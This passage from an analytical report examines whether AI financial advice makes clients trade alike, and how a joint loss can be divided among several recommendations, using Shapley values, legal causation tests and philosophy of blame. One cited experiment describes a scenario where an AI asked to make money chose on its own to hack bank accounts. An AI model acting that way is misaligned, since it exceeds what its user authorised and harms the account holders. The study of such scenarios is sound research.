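Clients' trades may also be less varied than the number of models suggests. Li and Bandyopadhyay (2026), in *Shared Models, Selective Trading, and Order Flow*, ran simulated markets with 15 traders, five each from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families, and changed only the wording of a company announcement. When an announcement of layoffs gave just the facts, the Mistral traders acted on 14% of their opportunities and placed 17.5% of all orders. When it included an explanation, they acted on 75% and placed 57%. Together, the 15 traders went from 54 net sales to 55 net purchases.

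In a second announcement, about a share issue, the wording raised Qwen's part of the orders by 48 percentage points and lowered Llama's by 61. The balance of buying and selling barely moved because the model families' responses offset one another. So the mix of models behind the orders can change a lot without showing up in the total.

Li and Bandyopadhyay then registered their predictions in advance and tested six new announcements. This time both versions stated the same facts, and one added a favourable and an unfavourable opinion. The opinions shifted an average of 21% of the trading decisions from one family to another, and 14% when the researchers repeated the test with different wording. In both tests, the traders bought less on balance in all six events. But in three events, different families gained in the second test, so nobody could use these results to predict which model will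 dominate after a given piece of news.

The three models are small and old, the markets are synthetic, and the researchers did not estimate whether prices became less accurate. The longer version of each announcement might also have had an effect simply because it was longer. Still, the study gives a supervisor a reason not to be reassured by the number of models in use. Fifteen varied traders can behave like five similar ones while ten of them choose to do nothing, and the company that writes the announcement has some influence over which traders stay out.

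### Copying others and thinking alike

Some evidence suggests that language models herd less than people do. In *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI*, US Federal Reserve researchers Hansen and Lee (2025) repeated an experiment with language models in place of the original 32 finance professionals. Traders act one after another on an asset that will turn out to be worth either 0 or 100. Each trader sees what earlier traders did and gets a private signal that is right 70% of the time. A trader herds if she ignores her own signal and follows the others.

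The professionals relied on their own signals in 46% to 51% of their decisions, depending on the version of the experiment, and four language models did so in 61% to 97%. In about 20% of cases the professionals would have made the same decision whatever their signal was. For the models the figure was 0% to 9%, and when they ignored their signals they traded against the crowd. Hansen and Lee conclude that there might be fewer bubbles if investors rely more on advice from language models.

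The models acted independently of the crowd partly by mistake. In one round, most of the earlier traders had bought, which was good evidence that the asset was valuable, and the price stood at 62. Claude 3.7 Sonnet considered only its private signal, which was bad, and reasoned that the asset was worth 30 on average and that it should sell. According to Hansen and Lee, a trader who also considered the earlier trades would have valued the asset at 83 and bought. When they gave the models guidance on maximising profit, the models followed the crowd in 47% of their decisions.

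More importantly, the experiment tests for herding, which Hansen and Lee define as copying others, and they state that model monoculture is outside their study. Every trader had a private signal, so traders who followed their own signals did different things. Clients who ask a chatbot about a falling fund have much less private information to give it, and the model reads the same news for all of them. In the main version of the experiment, three of the four models followed their signal every time. If those models were all given the same signal, they would make the same trade without copying each other.

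A variation on the experiment shows how a shared error can arise. When red signals stood for good news and green for bad, the models followed their signals properly in only 51% of decisions and did the opposite of what the signals implied in a quarter of decisions. They had presumably learned from human writing that red means losses, and this association misled them in the same direction.

### Evidence from real markets

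Robo-advisers have managed real money for long enough to leave a record. Development Asia's *Managing Herding Risks in the Republic of Korea’s Robo-Advisory Market*, by Nayul Kim of the Korea Institute of Finance, looks for herding in their daily returns with a measure called the cross-sectional absolute deviation,

CSAD = (|R₁ − Rₘ| + |R₂ − Rₘ| + … + |R*ₙ* − Rₘ|) / *n*,

where R₁ to R*ₙ* are the returns of the *n* robo-advisers on one day and Rₘ is their average. It is the typical distance between one robo-adviser's return and the average return.

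This distance normally grows with the size of the market's movement. Suppose one robo-adviser holds 40% in shares and another holds 80%, with the rest in cash. If shares fall by 1%, they lose 0.4% and 0.8%, and the CSAD is 0.2. If shares fall by 5%, they lose 2% and 4%, and the CSAD is 1.0. A CSAD of only 0.7 after a 5% fall would suggest that the two had moved closer together. Kim finds this kind of pattern in South Korea, where the CSAD grows more slowly during market shocks, and calls it a clear sign of herding.

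It is an ambiguous sign, because different assets often fall together in a crisis, and then portfolios that hold different things have similar returns even if no algorithm has traded. The article gives no figures for the size of the effect. The Korean services it covers had about 380,000 clients and $885 million in early 2026, and that sum is probably too small to move the wider market much. So the data are consistent with robo-advisers acting alike under stress, but they don't show that any client lost money because of it.

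The same kind of measure gives mixed results for the United States. Sabkha and Jbir, in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Herding and Systemic Fragility in Financial Markets*, applied it to the share prices of large American financial firms from 2010 to 2025 and estimated the firms' AI adoption from their annual reports. Greater adoption was not associated with more herding on average, but it was associated with more herding in downturns and less financial stress in normal times. However, the study measured herding in the firms' own share prices, so it provides little evidence about what the firms advised their clients to do.

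Studies of trading since the launch of ChatGPT in November 2022 come closer to advice. WashU Olin's *ChatGPT can level the playing field for retail investors* (2025) describes research in which private investors' trades began, almost immediately after the launch, to match the opinions that an AI system drew from the same information. They matched less during ChatGPT outages. UB School of Management's *When AI reads the fine print, markets begin to shift* summarises a study of companies whose financial filings AI could best explain. After the launch, private investors in these companies were more likely to trade in the same direction. But trading costs fell, short-term volatility became steadier, and professionals' advantage seemed to shrink. On this evidence, people traded more alike because more of them understood the filings.

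*When ChatGPT Stops Talking* (He, 2026) reaches a more pessimistic conclusion, using what is probably the most informative test so far. Between 2023 and 2024, ChatGPT had 21 complete outages during American stock market hours. The paper compares trading in 2,340 companies' shares during these outages with trading at the same times of day over the previous five trading days. Investors could not have planned for the outages, and the known causes were faults such as software bugs and power failures, so any differences in trading probably reflect the loss of ChatGPT.

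| Measure | Change while ChatGPT was unavailable |
|---|---|
| Private investors' trading volume | −5.6% |
| Price impact of trades | −15% |
| Effective spread, a measure of trading cost | −4.4% |
| Total volatility | −9.0% |
| Volatility specific to one company | −12.1% |
| Volatility common to an industry | −20.6% |
| Volatility common to the whole market | −27.5% |

During ChatGPT outages, people traded less, trading was cheaper and prices were less volatile. Share prices also moved together less, with a single common factor explaining 11.4% of the variation in returns across the market, compared with 17.0% at normal times. The volatility that shares have in common fell most, as the variance formula would predict if ChatGPT gives many people the same errors, because common errors don't cancel out as independent ones largely do.

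He also examined whether the common trades were good ones. When private investors sold heavily, prices tended to fall for about another 15 minutes and then recover over the next few days, which suggests that the sellers had overreacted. This pattern was weaker during outages, though only marginally significantly so. It was also weaker for companies with a lot of recent news, perhaps because ChatGPT then has more to draw on and gives more varied answers. That might help reconcile He's results with the more favourable ones for companies with detailed filings.

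The most striking result calls for caution because market-wide volatility is the same for every company, so the 1.6 million observations amount to 21 episodes. A fall of more than a quarter is also surprisingly large when private investors' trading dropped by less than 6%. The study had no data on users' questions, ChatGPT's answers or individual accounts, so the link from advice to trades is an inference. However, some investors will have switched to another chatbot during the outages, in which case the comparison understates the effect of AI in general.

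ChatGPT might also be following the market instead of leading it. Professor Wu, quoted in an article from CUHK Business School, studied investors' questions to an AI service and thinks the service reflects existing sentiment and has no independent influence on trading. The outages count against the strongest version of this view, since losing a service with no influence would not affect prices. Even an adviser that only repeats the prevailing mood could strengthen it by repeating it to everyone who asks, and Wu accepts that people who trust the answers might together push up a share's price.

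He also cites a more favourable study, of Italy's temporary ban on ChatGPT. The ban left investors with more correlated holdings and more volatile portfolios, so access to ChatGPT had apparently helped them to diversify. The two results are compatible, because a chatbot can persuade each of its users to spread their money over more shares and also lead them to buy and sell at the same moments. *AI, Opinion Ecosystems, and Finance* (Hirshleifer, Peng and colleagues, 2026) reports that the effect varies with the setting. AI-assisted posts on Seeking Alpha, a site for investment analysis, were associated with better-informed trading, while those on the forum WallStreetBets preceded greater volatility.

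### What clients gain individually

Anyone arguing against shared advice has to consider how much it can help the people who take it. For *On the Benefits of Robo-Advice in Financial Markets*, Lambrecht, Oechssler and Weidenholzer (2026) recruited 1,000 people in Britain to manage a £50 investment for ten weeks. Some invested on their own, some received recommendations from a robo-adviser fitted to their attitude to risk, and for others the robo-adviser carried out its recommendations unless they overruled it.

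Both kinds of robo-adviser helped people rebalance, offset one risk with another and avoid investments that were worse than an available alternative in every respect. The automatic version was worth almost £7.50 more to its users than investing alone, after allowing for the risks they took. By the last week, 38% of those without advice had put everything into the safe, cash-like option, compared with about 25% of those given recommendations and 0.4% of those using the automatic version.

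These benefits are large partly because of the experiment's design. The researchers knew the odds for every asset, so the advice was certain to be correct, whereas a real adviser has to estimate the odds and may get them wrong. The assets were also hypothetical, so the participants' trades could not move a market, and the experiment could not have detected crowding. It measures what good advice is worth to one person when nothing else changes.

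The result for cash still matters for crowding. People who hold on to their investments do not add to a wave of selling, and a robo-adviser that almost nobody overrules could keep many clients invested through a panic. But if the algorithm itself started selling, hardly anyone would overrule it.

### Whether anyone has lost money this way

None of these studies traces an actual market loss to common AI advice. The results from He come closest. They associate ChatGPT with higher trading costs and more volatile prices, but they don't identify any client who ended up poorer as a result or any crash that the advice caused. Regulators' warnings are conditional. Sarah Breeden, a deputy governor of the Bank of England, warned in June 2026 that AI trading agents could amplify volatility if they react in unison, according to Constantin (2026), in *Bank of England’s Breeden warns AI agents could trigger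 market meltdowns*. Jakubowski (2026), in *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress*, reports a similar warning in November from Jonathan Hall, a member of the Bank's Financial Policy Committee.

People usually cite trading programs as a real example. Ross and colleagues mention the Flash Crash of 2010, in which algorithms with similar rules briefly wiped almost $1 trillion off the value of American shares. This shows that similar algorithms can cause a crash together, but those algorithms were not advising clients. Meng and Chen point to the day in August 2024 when Japan's Nikkei index fell by 12.4% after a modest change in interest rates. They use it as an illustration and offer no evidence that AI caused the fall.

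The absence of a proven case is weak evidence of safety, because such a loss would be hard to recognise. Many clients may also not yet follow AI advice closely enough to move a market. Nearly one in five private investors used AI tools to choose or adjust their investments, according to an eToro report described by Katanich (2025), but that figure doesn't show how much money they moved or whether they moved it at the same time. To prove a loss, an investigator would need to know what the chatbot told its users, which of them traded because of it, and what the price would have been otherwise. The chatbot's developer has records of the advice, and the brokers have records of the trades. Linked accounts could, for the first time, give both sets of records to the developer, whose own advice is in question.

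## Dividing a joint loss among the recommendations that caused it

To divide Helen's loss among the recommendations, a court or an auditor has to estimate what she would have lost under other combinations of advice. The invented figures below show her loss beyond her capacity, in thousands of pounds. Where a recommendation is missing, the adviser recommended the opposite and Helen followed it. Without C, for example, she sold her employer's shares and kept the proceeds as cash.

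| Recommendations Helen followed | Loss beyond her capacity |
|---|---|
| None, or any one alone | 0 |
| A and B | 0 |
| A and C | 20 |
| B and C | 20 |
| A, B and C | 60 |

### Removing one recommendation at a time

Courts usually start by asking whether a loss would have happened anyway, which lawyers call the *but-for test*. Without A, Helen would still have followed B and C and lost 20, so removing A saves 40. Removing B also saves 40, and removing C saves 60. The savings total 140, more than twice the 60 she lost.

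The but-for charges overlap because every part of the loss required more than one recommendation. A and C together caused 20, B and C together caused another 20, and the remaining 20 appeared only when Helen followed all three. The but-for test charges each part in full to every recommendation it required, which gives 2 × 20 + 2 × 20 + 3 × 20 = 140.

Blaming the last recommendation avoids the double counting, but it puts all 60 on C. If Helen had asked about her shares in the spring and about borrowing at the end of the year, the same rule would have put all 60 on B, even though her investments and her loss would have been the same.

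Software developers have a similar problem when an AI agent, a system that carries out a task in many steps, gets something wrong. *DeFA* (2026) has a language model pick the single step that best explains the failure. *CausalFlow* (2026) applies a but-for test by replacing one step at a time and checking whether the task then succeeds. Shah (2026) points out in *Causal Agent Replay* that the step that does the damage, such as paying a refund, is usually not the one where the agent decided to do it. Single-step tests also fail when two steps cause harm only together. If the tester changes one step and leaves the other as it was, each seems fully responsible, but if the tester lets the agent redo the other step, each seems almost harmless.

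### Averaging over every order

The *Shapley value*, which Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953, divides the whole loss without counting any of it twice. To calculate it, we add the recommendations one at a time and assign each one the resulting increase in the loss. The increase depends on the order, so each recommendation's share is its average increase over all possible orders.

| Order | Charged to A | Charged to B | Charged to C |
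|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 0 | 0 | 60 |
| A, C, B | 0 | 40 | 20 |
| B, A, C | 0 | 0 | 60 |
| B, C, A | 40 | 0 | 20 |
| C, A, B | 20 | 40 | 0 |
| C, B, A | 40 | 20 | 0 |
| Average | 16.7 | 16.7 | 26.7 |

In general, if v(S) is the loss from a set S of recommendations and there are *n* recommendations in total, the share of recommendation *i* is the sum, over every set S that leaves out *i*, of

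|S|! (*n* − |S| − 1)! / *n*! × [v(S with *i*) − v(S)],

where |S| is the number of recommendations in S. The fraction is the proportion of orders in which exactly those recommendations come before *i*. For Helen, this amounts to splitting each part of the loss equally among the recommendations it needed. A gets half of the 20 that it caused with C and a third of the 20 that needed all three, which is 10 + 6.7.

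The case for using the Shapley value rests on a uniqueness theorem, which *On Blame Attribution for Accountable Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making* (Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic, 2021) proves for decisions that several agents make over time. Only the Shapley value meets three conditions: the shares add up to the whole loss, contributors that make the same difference get the same share, and a contributor's share depends only on what it adds to the loss and never falls when it adds more. Anyone who rejects the resulting shares therefore has to reject either the figures used to calculate them or one of these conditions.

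The figures are often the weak point, because most of them are losses from combinations of recommendations that were never followed. Three recommendations make eight combinations, and twenty make more than a million. Fund prices and loan terms are on record, so an investigator can calculate some of the missing losses, but whether Helen would have sold her shares in a panic is a guess. Suppose the loss from B and C could be anything from 10 to 30. Then A's share lies between 13.3 and 20, B's between 15 and 18.3, and C's between 25 and 28.3. Triantafyllou and colleagues propose a cautious rule for uncertainty about how agents behave, which never assigns an agent more blame than full information would justify. They name it after the jurist William Blackstone, who thought it better to let ten guilty people escape than to make one innocent person suffer. Such a rule would assign 13.3 to A, 15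 to B and 25 to C, and leave 6.7 unassigned.

The method also needs a complete list of causes. Suppose we add Helen's redundancy as a fourth cause, without which she would have lost nothing beyond her capacity. It accounts for 18.3 of the 60, C falls to 18.3, and A and B fall to 11.7 each. Splitting a cause also changes the division. If the adviser had delivered C in two messages, and Helen had needed both before she would keep the shares, each message would account for 18.3. C's total would then rise from 26.7 to 36.7 with no change in what Helen did.

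Sharma (2026), in *CausalLoss-Fin*, measured the effect of omitting possible causes. Simulated payment agents lost money either through their own decisions or because messages between computer systems went missing or arrived late. Sharma planted the causes in 545 episodes, so the right answers were known. A method that could examine only the agent's steps attributed the loss to the agent in all 365 episodes where the messages were at fault. By the same logic, an inquiry that considers only an adviser's recommendations will attribute losses caused by a recession to the adviser.

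Repairing one faulty message at a time let Sharma identify the cause whenever there was a single fault or two faults that were both needed to cause the loss. It failed in all 70 episodes where either of two faults was enough to cause it. Shapley values succeeded in every episode but took about 280 replays per episode. A search for the smallest set of faults whose repair removes the loss did equally well with 2.3 replays per episode. That search is probably the better tool for a company that only wants to prevent the next loss, and in Helen's case it would pick out C alone. However, Sharma could replay each episode exactly because the agents followed fixed programs, and nobody can replay a client's decisions that way.

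### When any two would have been enough

Now suppose that any two of Helen's recommendations would have caused the full loss of 60, and the third added nothing. Without A, she still loses 60 because of B and C. She also loses 60 without B alone or C alone, so under the but-for test none of the three caused the loss.

Lando and Schweizer (2021), in *Causation and the Incentives of Multiple Injurers*, discuss a standard legal example with the same structure, in which three people push a car over a cliff when two would have been enough. They show that the but-for test can also give people bad incentives in such cases. If Helen's recommendations came from three careless advisers, each could escape liability because the other two would have caused the loss anyway, so none would have a financial reason to take more care.

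The *NESS test* deals with this by treating an act as a cause if it was a necessary element of a set of conditions sufficient for the loss. A and B together are sufficient whatever happens with C, but B alone is not, so A is a necessary element of that set and therefore a cause. The same reasoning makes B and C causes. Richard Wright proposed the test in 1985, building on work by Hart and Honoré and by Mackie, according to *The Utility of the NESS Test of Factual Causation in Scots Law*.

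The test establishes only that something was *a* cause. Porter, Ryan and colleagues (2023), in *Unravelling Responsibility for AI*, suggest using it to trace AI incidents for this reason, since they want to avoid arguments about which cause was the most important. Wright himself, in *Identifying and Assigning Liability Among Multiple Legally Responsible Causes* (2021), separates causation from the questions of who is legally responsible and who must pay.

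The computer scientists Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl reach the same result in a different way, which Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, set out. In their account, A is an actual cause of the loss if three conditions hold:

- Helen followed A, and the loss happened.
- There is some change to the other facts after which the loss depends on A. Making that change while keeping A must not prevent the loss, even if any of the events that link A to the loss stay as they actually were.
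- The cause contains nothing superfluous.

In Helen's case, the change is to remove C. A and B still cause the loss, but now removing A would prevent it.

The detail about linking events matters when one cause takes effect before another can. Suppose a client has two loans, either of which would have lost her the house, and the first lender repossesses it. Under a but-for test, the first loan is not a cause, because she would have lost the house to the second lender anyway. Under Halpern and Pearl's account, the first loan is a cause and the second is not, because the second never led to a repossession. This result depends on the investigator's model recording which lender acted. If the model records only that she had two loans, both count as causes.

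Chockler and Halpern also define a *degree of responsibility*, 1/(*k* + 1), where *k* is the smallest number of other facts we have to change before the outcome depends on the cause. For each of Helen's recommendations in this version, *k* is 1, so the degree is one half. In an election won by 11 votes to 0, five other votes have to change before one person's vote decides the result, so each voter's degree is 1/6. If the vote is 6 to 5, each of the winner's voters has a degree of 1.

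Helen's three degrees of responsibility, each one half, add up to 1.5, so we can't use them to divide the money. As *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (2014) notes, the degree of responsibility does not behave like a probability, even though it lies between 0 and 1. The Shapley value would give each recommendation 20. The degree of responsibility also leaves out information that matters in the original case. The full loss of 60 there required all three recommendations, so each has a degree of 1, although C contributed to more of the loss than A or B did.

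The measure is more revealing when many clients sell the same fund on a chatbot's advice. If a million sell and 500,001 sales are enough to make the fund collapse, one client's sale becomes decisive only after we remove 499,999 others, so its degree of responsibility is one in 500,000. The chatbot's advice policy, treated as one cause, has a degree of 1.

### Compared with what?

All these methods compare what happened with a hypothetical alternative, and the choice of alternative can decide the result. Lando and Schweizer give the example of two firms that are each allowed to emit 10 units of pollution, where the damage equals the square of their total emissions. The first emits 15 and the second 25, so the damage is 40², or 1,600. If the first firm had kept to its limit, the damage would have been 35², or 1,225, so its excess caused 375. If it had emitted nothing, the damage would have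 been 25², or 625, so its emissions caused 975. Lando and Schweizer find near agreement that courts compare careless conduct with careful conduct rather than with doing nothing, although a court may use another comparison when evidence is missing.

For Helen, the first table compares each recommendation with its opposite, which turned out to be the best advice. Other baselines give very different Shapley shares.

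| What would have happened instead | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best advice in hindsight: leave the cash, don't borrow, sell the shares | 16.7 | 16.7 | 26.7 |
| No advice: Helen leaves the cash, doesn't borrow and keeps the shares | 30 | 30 | 0 |
| A competent adviser would have given A, but not B or C | 0 | 20 | 40 |
| A competent adviser would have given A and B, but not C | 0 | 0 | 60 |

C is assigned the largest part of the loss when it is compared with the best advice, but none when it is compared with no advice, because many people who get no advice keep their shares. The second comparison will often make a recommendation to do nothing look harmless. But Helen asked because she was considering a sale, so advice to sell might well have changed what she did.

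The fairest comparison is with a competent adviser, but it brings back the original difficulty. A competent adviser who answered each question without seeing the others might give all three recommendations, which would leave no loss to divide. If the adviser knew about A and B when Helen asked about her shares, C may be responsible for the whole loss. The main dispute in a case like hers would therefore be about what the competent adviser is assumed to know, rather than how to do the arithmetic. Whether falling short of that adviser counts as fault is a separate question.

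The same issue affects the formal work. Triantafyllou and colleagues compare agents with the best possible joint policy, which is a demanding standard for anyone giving advice before a recession. Sharma's reference is the best available policy without privileged information, and Sharma notes that a stronger reference policy would attribute more of the loss to the agent and less to unavoidable circumstances.

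### Later recommendations and what the adviser knew

The Shapley value averages over all six orders in which the three recommendations could have been given, though only one occurred. Helen's adviser gave A when she had savings and no new debt, and C when it could have known about both A and B. Because the method doesn't account for the actual order, it assigns the same share of the loss to a reasonable first recommendation and a reckless last one whenever their effects on the loss are the same.

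Using only the actual order would be too crude, since it would assign 0 to A, 0 to B and 60 to C, the same as blaming only the last recommendation. Sharma cites Kelen and colleagues' warning that "asymmetric" Shapley values, which account for causal order, can give counter-intuitive results outside a limited class of models. The ordinary Shapley value also has support in cases with a fixed order. *Blameworthiness in Multi-Agent Settings* (2019) reports that Ferey and Dehez applied it to legal claims where the damage from each act depends on earlier acts, and showed that it gave reasonable results.

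Chockler and Halpern define a person's *degree of blame* as their expected degree of responsibility, given what they knew before acting. In their example, ten marksmen shoot a prisoner, but only one rifle has live bullets and none of the marksmen knows which. The marksman with that rifle has a degree of responsibility of 1 and the others have 0, but all ten have a degree of blame of 1/10.

In Helen's case, suppose the chance of the recession was always one in ten. When the adviser recommended A, it estimated a one in five chance that B and C would follow, and when it recommended B, it estimated an even chance of C. All three were needed for the loss of 60, so the degree of blame is 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.02 for A, 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05 for B and 0.1 for C. C is now five times as blameworthy as A, which seems closer to most people's judgment. Chockler and Halpern add that the law may care more about what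 someone should have known. Otherwise, an adviser could be blamed less because it forgot A and B.

The Shapley value can also give perverse results when advisers know about each other's advice. Triantafyllou and colleagues think an agent should never get more blame for an action that leads to a better result when everyone else acts the same, but the Shapley value breaks this rule. For example, one adviser might handle a client's loans, badly, while another handles her investments. If the investment adviser ignores the bad loans, the client loses 60, although she would have lost nothing had the loans been good. If the investment adviser plans around them, she loses 50 whatever the loan adviser does. Under the researchers' version of the Shapley value, the investment adviser's share of the loss is 5 in the first case and 25 in the second. Planning around the loans saves the client 10, but it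 also rules out the zero loss that good advice from both would have produced.

Triantafyllou and colleagues prove that no method can satisfy the rule while also assigning the whole loss, treating equal contributors equally and assigning nothing to those who contribute nothing. Their alternative, *average participation*, calculates how much of the loss each group of contributors could have prevented and splits that amount equally among the members who make a difference to it. It then averages over all the groups. For Helen's original figures, it would assign 17.1 to A, 17.1 to B and 20 to C. That leaves 5.7 unassigned, and a client might reasonably ask who is responsible for it. The method also satisfies only a weaker version of the rule.

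In *Responsibility Gap and Diffusion in Sequential Decision-Making Mechanisms* (2025), Jiang and Naumov use a stricter definition of responsibility, under which people are responsible for an outcome only if they could have guaranteed that it would not happen, whatever anyone else did. There is a *responsibility gap* if the outcome occurs and nobody could have guaranteed its prevention, and *diffusion* if more than one person could have. People who act later know what was done before them, so they can sometimes guarantee that harm is prevented when those who acted earlier could not.

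Suppose three separate advisers gave A, B and C in that order. With the original figures, only the third could have guaranteed that Helen's loss stayed within her capacity, because withholding A or B would still have left a possible loss of 20 beyond it. But any of them could have prevented the full loss of 60, so responsibility for it is diffuse. When any two recommendations are enough to cause the loss, there is a gap in responsibility, because the first two advisers could not control what came after them, and by the time the third arrived, a recession was already certain to bring the loss.

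The gap disappears if one adviser gives all three recommendations, because that adviser could have stopped after the first. Jiang and Naumov note that a single decision-maker always avoids both gaps and diffusion. This is another argument against treating each chat session as a new adviser. With many advisers, checking for gaps may be impractical. Jiang and Naumov prove that it is computationally hard even when everyone acts only once and in a fixed order.

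Qi, Schölkopf and Jin (2024), in *Causal Responsibility Attribution for Human-AI Collaboration*, consider an AI system that can pass difficult cases to a person. They measure the blameworthiness of using the system as the increase in the probability of a bad outcome compared with a reference action, such as leaving every decision to people, and reduce it if the system saves money or effort. For a particular bad outcome, they hold the human reviewer responsible if the AI passed the case on and a person deciding alone would not have avoided the outcome. Otherwise, responsibility falls on the AI and on whoever designed its rule for passing cases on.

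The last part seems odd, since asking for help would have changed nothing. Qi and colleagues defend it by arguing that a responsible system should always consider whether a person could help. This would suit Helen's case, because showing that a human planner would have made the same mistake would not excuse an adviser that never asked about her debts. But the framework applies to single decisions. If a planner would have approved each recommendation separately, the framework would class the loss as unavoidable, although a planner who saw all three together might have prevented it.

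### How people divide causation in practice

People who judge such cases may not use any of these methods. *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (Carro and Lagnado, 2026) reports five experiments in which participants rated how much a user and an AI system had each caused a theft from bank accounts, on separate scales from 0 to 100. When the user asked the AI to make money and it chose to hack the accounts, participants gave the AI 80 and the user 42. When the user told it to hack the accounts, they gave the AI 62 and the user 82.

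The researchers then swapped the roles. When the AI told a person to hack the accounts and the person did so, the person got 83 and the AI 57. This version is closest to financial advice, because Helen moved the money herself. It suggests that people may hold clients largely responsible for following recommendations. But the effect could be much weaker for advice, because anyone can see that hacking is wrong, while Helen had no obvious reason to refuse a sensible-sounding answer.

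Ratings also depended on how the researchers divided the story. When they described the AI as two components, a language model that planned the theft and a tool that carried it out, the user's rating for causing the theft fell from 51 to 25, even though the user had done the same thing. Adding a developer who had skipped safety tests also lowered the user's rating but hardly affected the AI's. Human judgment seems to be as sensitive to the list of causes as the Shapley value is.

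In *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) asked 199 American mock jurors to divide fault for accidents involving generative AI among the victim, the user, the company deploying the system and the AI itself. About 36% put some fault on the AI. The researchers then explained that an AI system is not a legal person and cannot bear fault, and asked the jurors to divide the fault again.

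One juror first assigned 10% of the fault to the victim, 40% to the company, 35% to the user and 15% to the AI. The second time, without the AI, the same juror assigned 25% to the victim, 30% to the company and 45% to the user. The company's share fell, although the facts were the same and the remaining three had more fault to divide. In 73% of the cases where jurors had blamed the AI, at least some of its share moved to the victim or the user. Part of that is rescaling, since the remaining three shares have to total 100%. But in 27% of cases, the victim or the user got more than rescaling would explain. A client who follows a chatbot's financial advice is usually both the user and the victim, so either shift would increase her share of the fault.

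## Telling a bad advice policy from bad luck

Dividing Helen's loss among three recommendations does not show that any of them was bad advice. Some clients of a careful adviser will lose everything, even while many clients of a reckless one do well. To tell these advisers apart, an investigator has to decide whether to judge a single recommendation, the whole series or the advice policy behind it.

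### The recommendation, the series or the policy

The best case for judging each recommendation alone starts from the unfairness of hindsight. Derek Parfit's *What We Together Do* (1988) illustrates this with a flooded mine. Ten miners are in one of two shafts, and the rescuers have no idea which. Closing gate 1 saves all ten if they are in shaft A and none if they are in shaft B. Closing gate 2 does the reverse, and closing gate 3 saves nine in either case. The rescuers should close gate 3, because each of the others would save only five on average. Yet they know beforehand that another gate would save all ten. Judging by results would therefore condemn the right choice every time. Parfit thinks blame should depend on what people had reason to believe when they acted.

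Other arguments also support judging each recommendation separately. Helen chose which questions to ask and which answers to follow, and an adviser doesn't control those choices. If an adviser had to compensate people for every unlucky combination, it would have to charge for the risk or turn away people with little to spare.

These are good reasons not to judge advice by its results, but weaker reasons to ignore earlier recommendations, because a reviewer can judge the whole series by what the adviser knew when making each one.

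Parfit argues in *Five Mistakes in Moral Mathematics* (1984) that an act can be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together harm people. In his example, two people shoot a man at the same moment, and either shot alone would have killed him. Given what the other does, neither makes him worse off, so anyone who considers the effects of each act separately must conclude that neither did wrong. Parfit's principle would cover the version of Helen's case in which any two recommendations were enough to cause the full loss. He adds that several people can each do the best they can, given what the others do, and still act wrongly together.

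By 1988, Parfit had decided that he never needed to appeal to sets of acts. Each gunman acts wrongly because he has reason to believe that he will kill someone, whatever the other does. Parfit imagines a torturer's nephew who presses a button that makes many victims' pain imperceptibly worse. The torture machines are already half charged, and he argues that it makes no moral difference whether other torturers or a flash of lightning charged them. By the same reasoning, an adviser who answers Helen's question about her shares should allow for her missing savings, whether she spent them on its own recommendation or another company's, or a burglar took them.

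Parfit's change of mind has some support. In *Participation, Collective Impact, and Your Instrumental Significance*, Nefsky (2023) discusses Parfit's example of ten thousand people who can each pour a pint of water into a cart for ten thousand thirsty men. Nefsky argues that belonging to the group that relieves their thirst cannot by itself be a reason to add a pint, because the pint must also be able to do some good. Philosophers still disagree about whether the expected effects of single acts can explain all such cases, and *The inefficacy objection to consequentialism* argues against Parfit and others on this.

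If Parfit's later view is right, a reviewer can in principle judge recommendations one at a time, but must consider everything the adviser had reason to know. That includes what the client had already done and what she was likely to ask next, so in practice the reviewer has to review the series.

Harm that builds up across many users gives another reason to judge the policy. Kahn (2023), in *Essentially Aggregative Harm, Restraint, and Collectivization*, describes harm that results from many uncoordinated acts and is worse than the sum of the individual wrongs. One of Kahn's examples is systemic risk in financial markets. Nobody seems to be responsible for the whole of such a harm when, for instance, thousands of people independently sell the same fund. But if one chatbot told them all to sell, the advice came from a single policy, which one company could have changed.

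Judging the policy also reveals risks too small to notice in one file. Parfit's earlier chapter describes nuclear engineers who ignore any chance of one in a million. If there are many reactors, and each has many parts with that chance of causing a catastrophe on any given day, a catastrophe will come fairly soon. Similarly, a recommendation with a one in 100,000 chance of ruining the client would pass almost any review, but an adviser who gives it to 50 million people will ruin about 500 of them.

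The argument about clients' choices is also much weaker here. A policy covers how the adviser responds to whatever people ask, and a developer can predict that some will ask about borrowing without mentioning their savings. Judging the policy does not settle an individual complaint, though, because somebody still has to examine what that client heard and did.

### The self-torturer

A series in which every step seems right is a harder problem for anyone who judges recommendations one at a time. Warren Quinn's *The puzzle of the self-torturer* (1990) describes a man wearing a device that passes an electric current through his body. Its settings run from 0 to 1,000, and he cannot feel the difference between one setting and the next. Each week he can earn $10,000 by turning it up one setting, but he can never turn it down. The money seems worth taking every week, but if he always takes it, he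 ends up in so much pain that he would gladly give it all back to return to zero.

Quinn answers that the man should choose a reasonable stopping point in advance and keep to it. It is hard to explain why he should stop there when one more turn still looks like a good deal. One approach that *The Problem of Self-Torture* (White, 2015) considers is to ask when it is rational to revise an earlier intention.

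Arntzenius and McCarthy reply that neighbouring settings do differ. Suppose the man tries the settings many times in a random order and describes each one. He might call one setting "moderately painful" 3.7% of the time and the next one 4% of the time. That is evidence that the second setting is slightly more painful, and at some point the extra pain will no longer be worth $10,000.

In *Vague Projects and the Puzzle of the Self-Torturer*, Tenenbaum and Raffman object that this reply fails when every step is identical. Their example is a smoker for whom each cigarette carries the same small chance of causing cancer, so the thousandth is no worse a trade-off than the first. They conclude that a pattern of choices can be irrational even if no single choice in it is, which they call "top-down irrationality". If they are right, a reviewer could correctly approve every recommendation in a series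 and still be wrong to approve the series as a whole.

Elson disagrees in *Tenenbaum and Raffaman on Vague Projects, the Self-Torturer, and the Sorites*, comparing the puzzle to the ancient one about how many grains make a heap. Some grain must make the difference between a heap and no heap, and likewise some turn of the dial is not worth taking, although it may be impossible to say which. Elson also describes a precise version in which each payment is worth 5 units and the pain at setting *k* takes away about 1.333*ᵏ* units. The tenth turn is then the last one worth taking, and after the sixteenth the man would have been better off if he had never started.

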